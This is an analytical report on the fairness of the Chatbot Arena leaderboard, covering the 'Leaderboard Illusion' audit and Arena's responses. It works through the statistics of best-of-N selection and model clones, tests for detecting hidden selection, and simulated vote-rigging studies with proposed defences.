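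Arena said it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve visitors' experience. It also gave extra battles to new models, whose scores were still uncertain. The extra battles account for OpenAI's figure, which came from GPT-4.5 in the first days after its release.

Google's figure came from an unreleased model called enigma, which appeared in 52 of the 152 battles scraped on 31 January. Another unreleased Google model, goblin, appeared in 36. Together they supplied 88 of the 304 answers in those battles, or 29%. The rule for new models may explain this too, but it rewarded providers for entering more variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

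Arena also objected that the audit put open models at 8.8%, when the site's official figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. The audit separated "open-source" models, which have permissive licences, from "open-weight" models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose licences impose more conditions. Singh and colleagues reported that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, which leaves 8.9% for open-source models. The two open groups together received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena was right that 8.8% would be misleading for open models as a whole, but the audit had counted open-weight models separately.

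### Models that stopped appearing

The arena cannot keep every old model in its battles. LMArena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the team found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles, presumably per day, between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The team called these models "silently deprecated" because LMArena had almost stopped showing them and had not announced it.

The audit counts 205 quietly dropped models in addition to the 47 officially retired. That cannot be right if both counts refer to the same 243 models, because they add up to 252. The 205 probably already includes the official retirements. It is 84% of 243, which falls between the audit's rates for both kinds of retirement combined, 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for the two open groups. If all 47 are among the 205, LMArena quietly dropped 158 models, still more than three times the number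 on the official list.

LMArena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly. The claim that retirement affected open models more is less certain, because the difference of eight or nine points is modest and the team did not adjust it for model age or quality, which were among LMArena's reasons for retiring models.

Retiring a model can distort the scores of the remaining models as well as its own. The Bradley-Terry formula compares models that never met through their shared opponents. This works only if voters keep asking for roughly the same things, but the prompts changed between April 2023 and January 2025, when the English share fell from over 80% to nearly 50%.

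To show the effect, the team simulated 2,000 battles among four imaginary models, A to D, on two kinds of task. Model D beat B only 10% of the time on the first kind and 80% on the second. Early battles used mostly the first kind and later battles mostly the second. When D left halfway through, its score reflected mostly the tasks it was bad at. A and D then ranked lower, and B and C higher, than in a simulation in which D stayed.

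Arena claims in its current policy that reweighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how it samples the models. Reweighting can correct for pairs that rarely meet, but not for the absence of battles between a retired model and its rivals on new kinds of prompts.

A second simulation examined gaps in the network of battles. The formula gives every model a unique, finite strength only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. The mathematician Lester Ford proved this in 1957. If no battles connect two groups, the data can't determine the difference in strength between them. In the simulation, which had seven models and a restricted set of pairings, the formula ranked the four weakest in the wrong order.

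Both simulations use win rates and pairings that the team chose to show what could go wrong, so they do not measure how far the real rankings had moved. The team also did not show that the arena's network had split into disconnected groups of models. Such a split seems unlikely with so many long-lived models in the arena, and the shift in prompts is the more realistic problem.

### Training on arena data

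A company that receives a fifth of the arena's data could use it to train models that arena voters like. To estimate the benefit, the team trained three versions of one of Cohere's base models, which has 7 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their mix of training data, of which arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70%. The team compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts selected from the arena, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the better answers. They also compared the versions' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the models had improved in general.

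| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the audit's headline gain of 112%, but general knowledge did not improve. The margin of error with 500 prompts is only about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the higher win rate.

Arena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment did not show a 112% gain in Chatbot Arena. The team relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and arena rankings, but that correlation was measured across a varied collection of models. It does not show that a model trained on arena conversations would gain as much with human voters. Some of what the model learned may have raised its scores with GPT-4o, the judge, more than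 it would with people.

MMLU is also a weak control, because a multiple-choice test can miss a real improvement in writing or coding. "The Leaderboard Illusion" treats the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena, but another set of open-ended questions, from outside the arena, would have tested this better. The experiment makes a good case that arena data helps a model answer arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how much of that help would carry over to ordinary use.

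Memorised questions probably account for little of it. In Cohere's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. LMArena reported that about 70% of each month's prompts were new, which implies more repetition, presumably because it used a looser definition. Judging by the audit's numbers, a lab would gain much more from learning what kinds of question visitors ask and what kinds of answer they prefer.

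The team thought companies were probably already training on their arena data, though it had no direct evidence. Companies have a clear incentive to do so, and LMArena shared the data with providers partly to help them improve their models.

### From the preprint to the NeurIPS paper

Arena wrote in its reply that it was working with the authors to amend the paper. The version accepted at NeurIPS 2025 has a revised abstract, and one change directly addresses an objection. The preprint described gains of up to 112% "on the arena distribution". The later abstract reports these gains on ArenaHard, which it describes as a test set drawn from that distribution. The new wording makes readers less likely to think that a model had doubled its win rate with human voters.

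The authors also took the company names out of the abstract. Meta became "one provider", and Google and OpenAI became "the top two providers". The estimated shares stayed at 19.2% and 20.4%. Their conference slides still name the companies, so this looks like a change of tone rather than a retraction.

The new sentence about Meta is less accurate than the old one in one respect. It says a provider tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position on the leaderboard", but Meta had not released the version of Maverick that ranked second.

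The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still describes private testing as "undisclosed" and says it benefits "a handful of providers". Both claims remain in dispute, as does the size of the boost from selection. The word "undisclosed" could have been more precise, since LMArena had disclosed private testing but not the testing of many variants at once. Peer review also did not settle whether LMArena favoured some providers, because the evidence would be in LMArena's correspondence with them.

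### What Arena has changed

LMArena made some changes within months. Its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed all providers to test multiple variants. The company began a public list of retired models on 15 June and promised to publish, from 1 July, every vote behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the ranking.

Another of Arena's promises changed when it became a rule. In its reply to the audit, Arena had said that if a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. The current rule covers every model that a provider has tested anonymously, even if there was only one, but it no longer gives a number of votes.

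Arena has also adopted rules to guard against a repeat of the Maverick episode. A provider who wants a score before a model's general release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and publicly announce that the release will follow within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

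None of this applies to a private variant that the provider decides not to release. Arena explains in its FAQ that a code-named model gets a public score only if it meets "the company's criteria for public release" as well as Arena's own requirements. The provider can see the private result before applying its own criteria.

Set against the audit's five recommendations, the policy online in late October 2026 looks like this:

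| The audit's recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant and forbid withdrawals | Providers can withdraw private variants, and Arena reports the results only to them |
| Set the same public limit on variants for every provider | Providers can test several variants, with no published limit |
| Adopt clear retirement rules that treat open and proprietary models evenly | Arena publishes a list of retired models but gives examples of reasons instead of fixed rules |
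| Choose the pairs of models whose results are most uncertain | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments at Arena's discretion |
| Disclose all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Arena discloses retirements but makes no commitment to disclose the rest |

Arena has therefore documented its practices more clearly but kept the one that the authors most wanted to end. It may also have widened the data advantage. In 2024, LMSYS told providers of unreleased models that they would receive up to 20% of the votes. Under the current policy, Arena promises them conversation data to help improve their models, with no such limit stated.

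Arena also no longer promises to publish every vote. By 30 April 2026, it was committing only to release "a fraction" of its data, and the October policy has the same wording. A complete record of votes and model names would have let anyone calculate how often each public model appeared and when it stopped appearing. Without one, the next auditors will have to scrape the site again, and they will be able to identify models by asking who made them only as long as providers let the models answer.

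## How much choosing the best of many submissions inflates a score

In its reply to the 2025 audit, Arena estimated that a lab gains about 11 points by testing many variants and publishing only the best, given 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The audit had estimated a gain of about 100 points. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about how much the variants differ in quality.

### The luckiest of N scores

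Suppose a lab submits N identical copies of a model, and each gets *n* votes against opponents of about the same strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* derives the standard error for this case. At a 50% win rate, each vote carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of statistical information about the model's strength, so the standard error of the strength is 1/√(0.25*n*), or 2/√*n*. Multiplying by 173.7 converts it to Arena points:

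$$\sigma = \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 3,000 votes, σ is 6.3 points. If a lab submits once, its score is as likely to be 6 points too high as 6 points too low, so noise doesn't raise the score on average.

A lab that keeps only the highest of N scores does gain. Let F(x) be the probability that one copy scores x or less. The highest score is x or less only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)^N when the copies' errors are independent. The expected gain over the model's true score μ is then

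$$E[\text{highest score}] - \mu = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right) dx$$

A probability between 0 and 1 shrinks when multiplied by itself, so the gain is positive for any N above 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the integral equals σ times a constant that depends only on N, which is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The best of fifty identical copies therefore scores about 2.25 × 6.34 = 14.3 points above its true strength.

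| Identical copies tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 27 (the audit's count for Meta) | 22.0 | 12.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 24.7 | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 15.9 | 8.7 |

Extra copies soon stop helping much. At 3,000 votes each, ten copies are worth about 10 points, and ninety more add only another 6.

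*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the 50-copy case because it uses the formula σ√(2 ln N), which is really an upper bound. To see why, write ε for each copy's error and take any positive number *t*:

$$e^{t\,E[\max \varepsilon]} \;\le\; E\left[e^{t \max \varepsilon}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} E\left[e^{t\varepsilon_k}\right] \;=\; N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by *t* and setting *t* = √(2 ln N)/σ gives the formula. The middle step replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms, so the bound is higher than the true gain. For two copies, it is more than twice as high.

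Ties may explain why Arena's 11 points is below 14.3. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so it adds less noise than a win or a loss. If 40% of the votes were ties, the standard error would fall to 4.9 points and the expected gain to 11.0. Arena's reply doesn't give a tie rate, so this is a guess.

Fourteen points is a small difference in quality but can noticeably change a model's rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) noted that the top model on Arena beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time. That win rate implies a gap of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place, so 14 points of luck would raise a model nearly five places.

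### Eleven points or a hundred

The audit's headline simulation did not use identical copies. It gave the variants different true strengths, spread around an average of 1200. If σ_true is the standard deviation of those strengths and *c* is the constant for N variants, the expected gain becomes

$$c_N \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With enough spread, this formula can produce almost any number. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that is apparently the analysis Arena's reply links to, made this objection. According to the note, the auditors drew scores from a bell curve and plotted the highest instead of simulating votes, so the width they chose for the curve determined the result. In the note's own simulation, which used identical submissions, the effect was about ten times smaller.

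The auditors seem to have redone the analysis. *The Leaderboard Illusion* now describes generating battles and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to them, and reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. But the section's opening summary still gives a gain of about 100 points from just 10 variants. The first gain requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second requires about 65. The main objection still applies, because even when simulating votes the auditors had to choose how much the variants differed.

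Arena also made a choice. Identical copies have a spread of zero, and a lab has little reason to test 50 of them.

The formula also shows how much of the gain is luck. When a variant scores above the average of its group, the share of the excess that comes from noise is, on average, σ² divided by (σ_true² + σ²). For the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each:

| Spread in true strength (standard deviation) | Expected gain | Part that is luck | Part that is real |
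|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |
| 40 | 91 | 2 | 89 |

The larger the total gain, the smaller the share that comes from luck. A lab could gain close to 100 points this way, but nearly all of that would come from finding a variant that voters prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the whole gain "bias" and warns that it doesn't vanish however many votes come in. This is confusing, because with unlimited votes the published score would be exactly right for the published model. Arena's reply is more convincing. It said that any non-trivial boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best one.

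The auditors still have a reasonable argument about fairness. In another of their simulations, a lab with a weaker family of models tested several and published the best, and it overtook a lab with a stronger family that submitted only once. Voters might well prefer the winning model, but the ranking would then partly measure how many variants each lab had tried.

### Two copies of the same model

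The auditors also tried this on the live site. In March 2025 they entered the twin checkpoints without telling LMArena that they were the same model. Both were copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives their scores as 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena gave the lower score as 1054, with overlapping intervals, and complained that the auditors had left out the margins of error. The paper now includes them, at about ±21 points for each copy. With those margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time.

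Singh, Nan and colleagues were still presenting the experiment at NeurIPS 2025 as evidence that providers can skew scores upwards by withdrawing the worse ones. It illustrates this, because a lab free to choose would have published the 1069 score. It is much weaker as a measurement, because two noisy scores almost always differ and one pair gives little information about the average gain.

The paper also wrongly calls the result a very conservative lower bound. A lab that submitted only once would have been equally likely to get either score, so choosing the higher one added half the gap on average, or about 8 points. In theory, the gain from two copies with these margins is about 6 points. Ten copies would have made a better test, but the auditors stopped at two to take up less of the voters' time.

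The auditors also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some benchmarks. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Their intervals overlap slightly, but equally strong models would end up 38 points apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other. Taken at face value, the gap implies a spread of about 24 points in true strength. A lab testing 50 such variants could expect to gain about 55 points, most of it from real differences in strength.

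That estimate comes from one pair, which may not be typical. The paper describes the plotted scores as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained by the two models". If the auditors took the widest gap from several readings, the 3% is too low and the 24 points is too high.

### What new votes remove

Arena argued that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because the site keeps collecting votes. The new votes are free of the bias, but if Arena keeps the old ones, they only dilute it. When a lab has chosen a variant on *n* votes and *m* more arrive after release, a share *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the bias remains. If the best of 50 copies with 3,000 votes each gains 14 points, nearly 9 would be left after 2,000 new votes, the number Arena proposed to wait for in 2025. Getting down to 1.4 points would take 27,000 new votes. How long that takes depends on the model's traffic, and a lab that mainly wants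 a headline on launch day doesn't need the gain to last.

Arena could remove the luck immediately by discarding the private votes at release, though the margin of error would be wider for a while. Hays and colleagues treat this as a condition of safe private testing, because providers can't benefit from noise in the test votes if those votes never count towards the public ranking.

Collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage of a variant that suits voters' taste. If Meta had left its experimental Maverick in the arena for another million votes, its score would have become more precise, but there is no reason to expect it would have fallen. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing before release helps labs fit their models to what millions of people like. That is reasonable if arena voters want what other users want, but the complaints about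 Maverick's long, emoticon-filled answers suggest that sometimes they don't.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, modelled tuning for fixed benchmarks as a game in which developers put effort into test-specific training to climb the ranking. They proved that under current benchmarks this game generally has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer could always gain by changing its own effort. If the organiser first trains every model on the same small amount of task data, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which developers stop tuning for the test and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

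### When a clone pays

A lab can also benefit from luck by publicly releasing several near-identical models and letting the highest-ranked one represent it. Earlier work showed that clones can distort Bradley-Terry rankings when groups of voters have different tastes. Hays and colleagues proved that clones can help a lab even when Bradley-Terry describes the voters perfectly, because the number of votes is limited.

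Hays and colleagues separate two effects. The "lottery ticket" effect always helps the lab, because each clone collects its own votes, with its own luck, and only one copy needs to do well. The "new competitor" effect comes from the clone's battles with other models, which shift those models' scores and can help or hurt the lab. They proved that this second effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair, although in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted another model by up to 15 places.

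Cloning a model helps a lab when the lab has a chance of finishing first but isn't certain to. The paper's result requires that, on some leaderboards the lab cares about (the overall ranking, say, or the one for open-weight models), this model has a probability of at least δ of finishing first, and there is also a probability of at least δ that none of the lab's models does. If those leaderboards make up at least a share ε of everything the lab cares about, then with enough models and enough votes per pair, one more copy raises the lab's expected payoff. Cloning doesn't help if the model has no chance of finishing first, because the clone has no chance either, or if the lab is already certain to win.

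The theorem requires many votes to keep the new competitor effect small. More votes also leave less room for luck, so the condition on δ ensures that the result is still uncertain.

If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one lab instead enters five copies of its model, there are 14 equally good entries and its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues simulated how cloning might affect real leaderboards. They took the scores from Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 and treated them as the models' true strengths. For each model in turn, they added one to five clones, simulated votes using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair of models, and recorded the rank of the highest-ranked copy. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards,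 which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and for models whose scores were close to those of many others. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes.

The very best models gained almost nothing, partly because a model that is always in the top three can climb at most two places. In the simulations, a lab in the middle of the table therefore gained more than one competing for first place, even though the theory is about winning. The researchers also assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula was exactly right and that Arena's scores had no error, so the figures are illustrations, not estimates of what any lab has gained.

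### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, that doesn't require the arena to recognise clones. Each lab submits a ranking of its own models. The arena fits scores as usual, then lowers some of them so that no model scores higher than any model its own lab ranked above it.

Suppose a lab enters two identical copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1490 and copy 2 scores 1510, the rule cuts copy 2 to 1490, so the lab's best score is 1490. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps its 1510 and copy 2 its 1490. In both cases the lab's best score is whatever copy 1 earned. Entering the second copy doesn't help because the lab has to rank the copies in advance, when it can't know which will be luckier.

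The guarantee is approximate. Given enough models and enough votes per pair, a lab can gain at most a small amount by doing anything other than submitting each distinct model once, whatever ranking it reports. This maximum shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair. The proof assumes that voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, every pair of models gets the same number of votes, the models' strengths stay within a fixed range, and labs submit everything at once. Arena violates the equal-votes assumption because it adjusts how often models appear.

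In the same simulations, clones gained essentially nothing on average under this rule, although a few models on the sparser leaderboards still rose by about two places. The rankings also became more accurate, because the labs' knowledge corrected some of the noise. This held even with errors added to the labs' rankings, until there were about as many wrongly ordered pairs as models.

Labs may have reason to misreport how their own models rank. For example, a lab might have a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, where only the open one has a chance of winning a leaderboard. If the lab honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the open one's score, so the lab is better off ranking the open model first. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, though two models could then appear in a different order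 on different leaderboards. Another version of the rule ignores a lab's ranking of two models once the votes clearly separate them, so a wrong ranking does no lasting damage.

The rule's most serious weakness is that models arrive one after another on a real arena, so a lab could enter a clone, look at its score, rank the next clone above it, and continue until one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. The rule also doesn't prevent selective submission, because a lab that tests 27 variants privately and publishes one has only one model to rank.

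### Looking for hidden selection

Science has a similar problem when researchers run many analyses and publish only the ones that worked. Scientists have developed tests for signs of the missing results in the published ones. An analyst could try these tests on launch scores, which are models' scores when they first appear on the leaderboard. Neither *The Leaderboard Illusion* nor Hays and colleagues did so, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how well each test would work.

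**The p-curve** plots the statistically significant p-values from a set of studies. If there is no real effect, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so half are below 0.025. A real effect pushes them towards zero. Researchers who adjust an analysis until it barely reaches significance produce a cluster of p-values just under 0.05.

For an arena, each p-value could come from a test of whether a new model is stronger than its maker's previous one. An outsider could calculate it roughly from the published scores and margins, or more exactly from the votes. But a lab that always publishes its best variant doesn't produce a cluster of p-values near 0.05. Suppose 27 variants are no better than the old model, the tests are independent, and the lab reports the smallest p-value. About 66% of the significant results will then fall below 0.025, so the curve will look like evidence of real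 progress.

**The excess-significance test** compares the number of significant results with the number expected from the studies' statistical power. If each of 20 models had a 30% chance, judging by its later votes, of showing a significant lead over the previous best at launch, about six should have shown one. Twelve or more would be suspicious, because that would happen by chance only about once in 200 times. The analyst would need the number of votes each model had at launch and an estimate of its strength from later votes alone. But comparing those later votes directly with the launch score uses more of the information.

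**Bunching** means an unusual number of results just past a threshold. The obvious threshold in an arena is the leader's score, and old copies of the leaderboard are enough to check how many new models landed slightly above it. No natural process makes scientific results collect just below p = 0.05, but an honest lab trying to beat a rival may well stop and release its model as soon as it succeeds. A lab that picks the highest of many scores has no reason to land just above the leader's.

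A fall in score after release is the most promising sign of selection, because luck in the private votes doesn't carry over to new ones. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 10,000 after release. Without selection, the two scores should be equal on average, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 7.2 points. A fall of more than 11.9 points would then happen by chance 5% of the time. The score would fall by that much a little over half the time if the lab had published the best of 27 identical variants, but only about a fifth of the time if it had chosen from five.

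If the variants really differed in quality, luck would account for less of the winner's score. In the earlier example with a spread of 20 points, luck added only about 4 points to the score of the best of 50 variants. An analyst would need about 18 such launches to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall that small. A large company might make that many launches over a few years, but the test wouldn't be feasible for a single suspicious model.

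Ideally, Arena would publish separate scores for the votes before and after release. If it doesn't, an outsider could estimate them from two copies of the leaderboard saved at different times. If a model goes from 1500 with 3,000 votes to 1490 with 13,000, the 10,000 new votes must have averaged about (13,000 × 1490 − 3,000 × 1500)/10,000 = 1487, which is 13 points below the original score, even though the published score fell by only 10. This works only if Arena kept the old votes and weighted all votes similarly.

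The analyst must also include every launch, because leaders tend to fall even when nobody has hidden anything. The model at the top of a noisy ranking is more likely than most to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on fixed benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models shared the lead with 79.2%, and the paper attributed 0.9 percentage points of that to luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

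Their method draws smaller random samples of the tasks, ranks the models on each sample, and measures how much higher each winner scores on the sample than on the full set. It then scales this difference down to match the full number of tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. None of the 14 was an arena. The method also needs results for every candidate, so it can't correct for variants that a lab has withdrawn.

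A score can also fall after launch because the prompts change or the lab updates the model without announcing it. If Arena disclosed which models had private testing, comparing them with models that went straight to the public leaderboard would help rule out these causes. Even then, a fall would show only that the launch score was lucky, not how many variants the lab had tried. If a variant won because it suited voters' taste, its score would not fall.

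## Experiments that add false votes to recorded data

Vote rigging, unlike selective submission, requires false votes. Researchers have no confirmed case to study, so they have simulated it. They take votes that the arena has released, calculate the ranking, add or change some votes as a manipulator would, and recalculate the ranking. Because they know which votes are false, they can see how far a model moves in the ranking and what traces the manipulator would leave.

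None of these experiments tried to change a live ranking, since their false votes would have misled the public. Their figures therefore describe an arena that counts every vote it receives. The real site has defences that make it harder to rig, and by 2025 it was adding logins and a second bot check, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. No simulation shows how many false votes would get past those defences.

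*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes the closest thing to a live test. In October 2024, the researchers had a program send 100 prompts to the site and vote "tie" each time, to avoid contaminating the data. The site accepted the votes but may have silently discarded them.

### Careless votes and false votes

Zhao and colleagues used 55,000 recorded votes on 64 models for their main experiment. They picked three older open-weight models and replaced a share of the votes. Some replacements were random, to imitate visitors who click without reading, and others favoured the chosen model.

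| Model | Original rank | Rank with 10% random votes | Rank with 10% votes for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes alone moved two of the models five places, one up and one down. A five-place change in this part of the ranking is therefore weak evidence of rigging. Some of the changes after deliberate rigging also look like noise. For example, Llama-2-7b-chat fell from 21st to 23rd with 1% of votes rigged in its favour.

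A single vote rarely shows whether the voter was careless, dishonest or just unusual. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities like reasoning and writing style. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest of the 20 results was 0.27, and five were below zero. The sample was small, but the students had clear instructions and were trying hard. An arena that discarded every vote others disagreed with would therefore lose many honest ones. A manipulator who asked open-ended questions could also pass off false votes as honest disagreement.

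### 696 votes and 45,000 battles

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulates an attack using 1.67 million votes from about 477,000 users on 129 models. The team included three members of the Chatbot Arena project, who supplied the simulation software. Models' writing styles differ enough that people can often tell which one wrote an anonymous answer, and the team assumed that its attacker would be right 95% of the time. The attacker votes only when the target seems to be present and otherwise leaves the battle.

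| Target | Move | Votes | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13b | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| Llama-13b | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The paper states that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which holds for 14 of the 16 one-place moves in its main results. Of the other two, raising GPT-4o mini from fourth to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took 3,125. GPT-4o already had more than 77,000 votes, so each false vote made less difference.

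The number of battles matters more to an investigator. When 129 models are equally likely to appear, each is in only 1.6% of battles, so the attacker who lifted Gemini to first place voted in about one of every 65 battles and abstained from the other 98%. However, the paper's count seems to leave out the roughly 2,200 mistaken votes that an attacker who is wrong 5% of the time would also cast, so the true abstention rate would probably be nearer 94%. Honest visitors also leave battles without voting, but few would open thousands of battles and keep voting for the same model. Only Arena could see this pattern, because public data releases omit abandoned battles.

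False votes leave a much fainter trace when the target is new, because a new model can appear in a larger share of battles. If an unreleased model appeared as often as Google's enigma did on its busiest day in the 2025 audit, an attacker would need only about 2,000 battles to cast 696 votes. Zhao and colleagues came across similarly frequent sampling by accident when two Yi-Lightning models, released two days later, gave a fifth of the answers to their 100 prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warned that Arena may make manipulation easier by telling providers when testing starts and which code name their model has. A provider with that information would know when it could cast its false votes in the fewest battles.

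An attacker can also avoid abstaining with few or no extra battles. Raising Claude from fifth to first took 206,000 battles when the attacker abstained in those without Claude, 192,000 when it voted at random in them, and 194,000 when it called them ties. But random votes don't follow the crowd's preferences, and the same team designed a test to look for that.

### Votes between other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who uses every battle to help a target model, even when the target isn't in it. The attacker tries to recognise both models and casts whichever vote helps the target most. For example, a vote against a rival just above the target lowers that rival's score. They tested one version that needs the full record of past votes and another that needs only the public scores.

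The experiments used the same 129-model arena and six target models, whose average rank was 92nd. With 5,000 votes, both versions of the attack raised the targets five places on average, while an attacker who only voted for the target gained one place at most. With 20,000 votes, the gains were ten places and five places, respectively. Even when the target never appeared in a battle, 20,000 votes on other models raised it five or six places.

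Min and colleagues report in their abstract that the manipulation takes "hundreds of new votes". They count every battle as a vote, so the figure to compare this with is 45,000, not 696. Hundreds of votes may be enough to gain a single place in a crowded part of the ranking, since 5,000 votes gained five places there, but they would have little effect near the top. For 22 better-known models, the new strategies gained only about two places on average, apparently with 20,000 votes each. One version raised GPT-4o from third to second, and the other didn't change its rank. Even so, 20,000 votes is far fewer than the 60,000 battles in the earlier simulation.

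The attack remained fairly effective under harder conditions. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by no more than two places. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, 23,000 recorded votes and realistic errors in identifying the models, the two versions of the attack raised four targets by averages of about five and three places.

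This attacker doesn't abstain from 98% of battles, but it often has to vote against the model that most people prefer. Min and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Blocking repetition.** The arena temporarily ignores a user who makes the same choice many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 repeats, this removed 80% of the gain of an attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent. It should do little against one whose choices vary from battle to battle.
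- **Comparing users with the crowd.** A statistical test caught attackers who voted at random, and also the version that uses past votes. When that version cast about a fifth of its votes honestly, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. The version that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without this disguise.
- **Discarding upsets.** The arena ignores any vote against a model that past scores make a strong favourite. With the cut-off at a 70% chance of winning, the attacker still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. With the cut-off at 90%, the filter made almost no difference.

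Discarding upsets would also distort an honest ranking. If one model wins 75% of honest votes against another, a 70% cut-off discards the other 25%, and the favourite then appears to win every new battle. The gap between their scores would widen even if nobody cheated. Min and colleagues measured how much the filter hindered the attacker but not how much distortion it caused.

### Why other models matter: the Borda count

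*Leaderboard Hacking* explains these weaknesses by comparing arenas with the Borda count, an old voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and each candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier shown that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the preferences of people with different tastes implicitly produces the same ranking as a Borda count.

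The link is easiest to see when every pair of models meets equally often, say *n* times. The best-fitting strengths are then the ones that make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number:

$$\text{wins of } A = n \sum_{j \neq A} P(A \text{ beats } j)$$

A stronger model has a higher expected number of wins, so ranking models by Bradley-Terry strength is the same as ranking them by total wins. A candidate's Borda score is also a total of wins, one for each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. Arena's pairs of models don't meet equally often, but its weighting of votes brings the Bradley-Terry and Borda methods closer.

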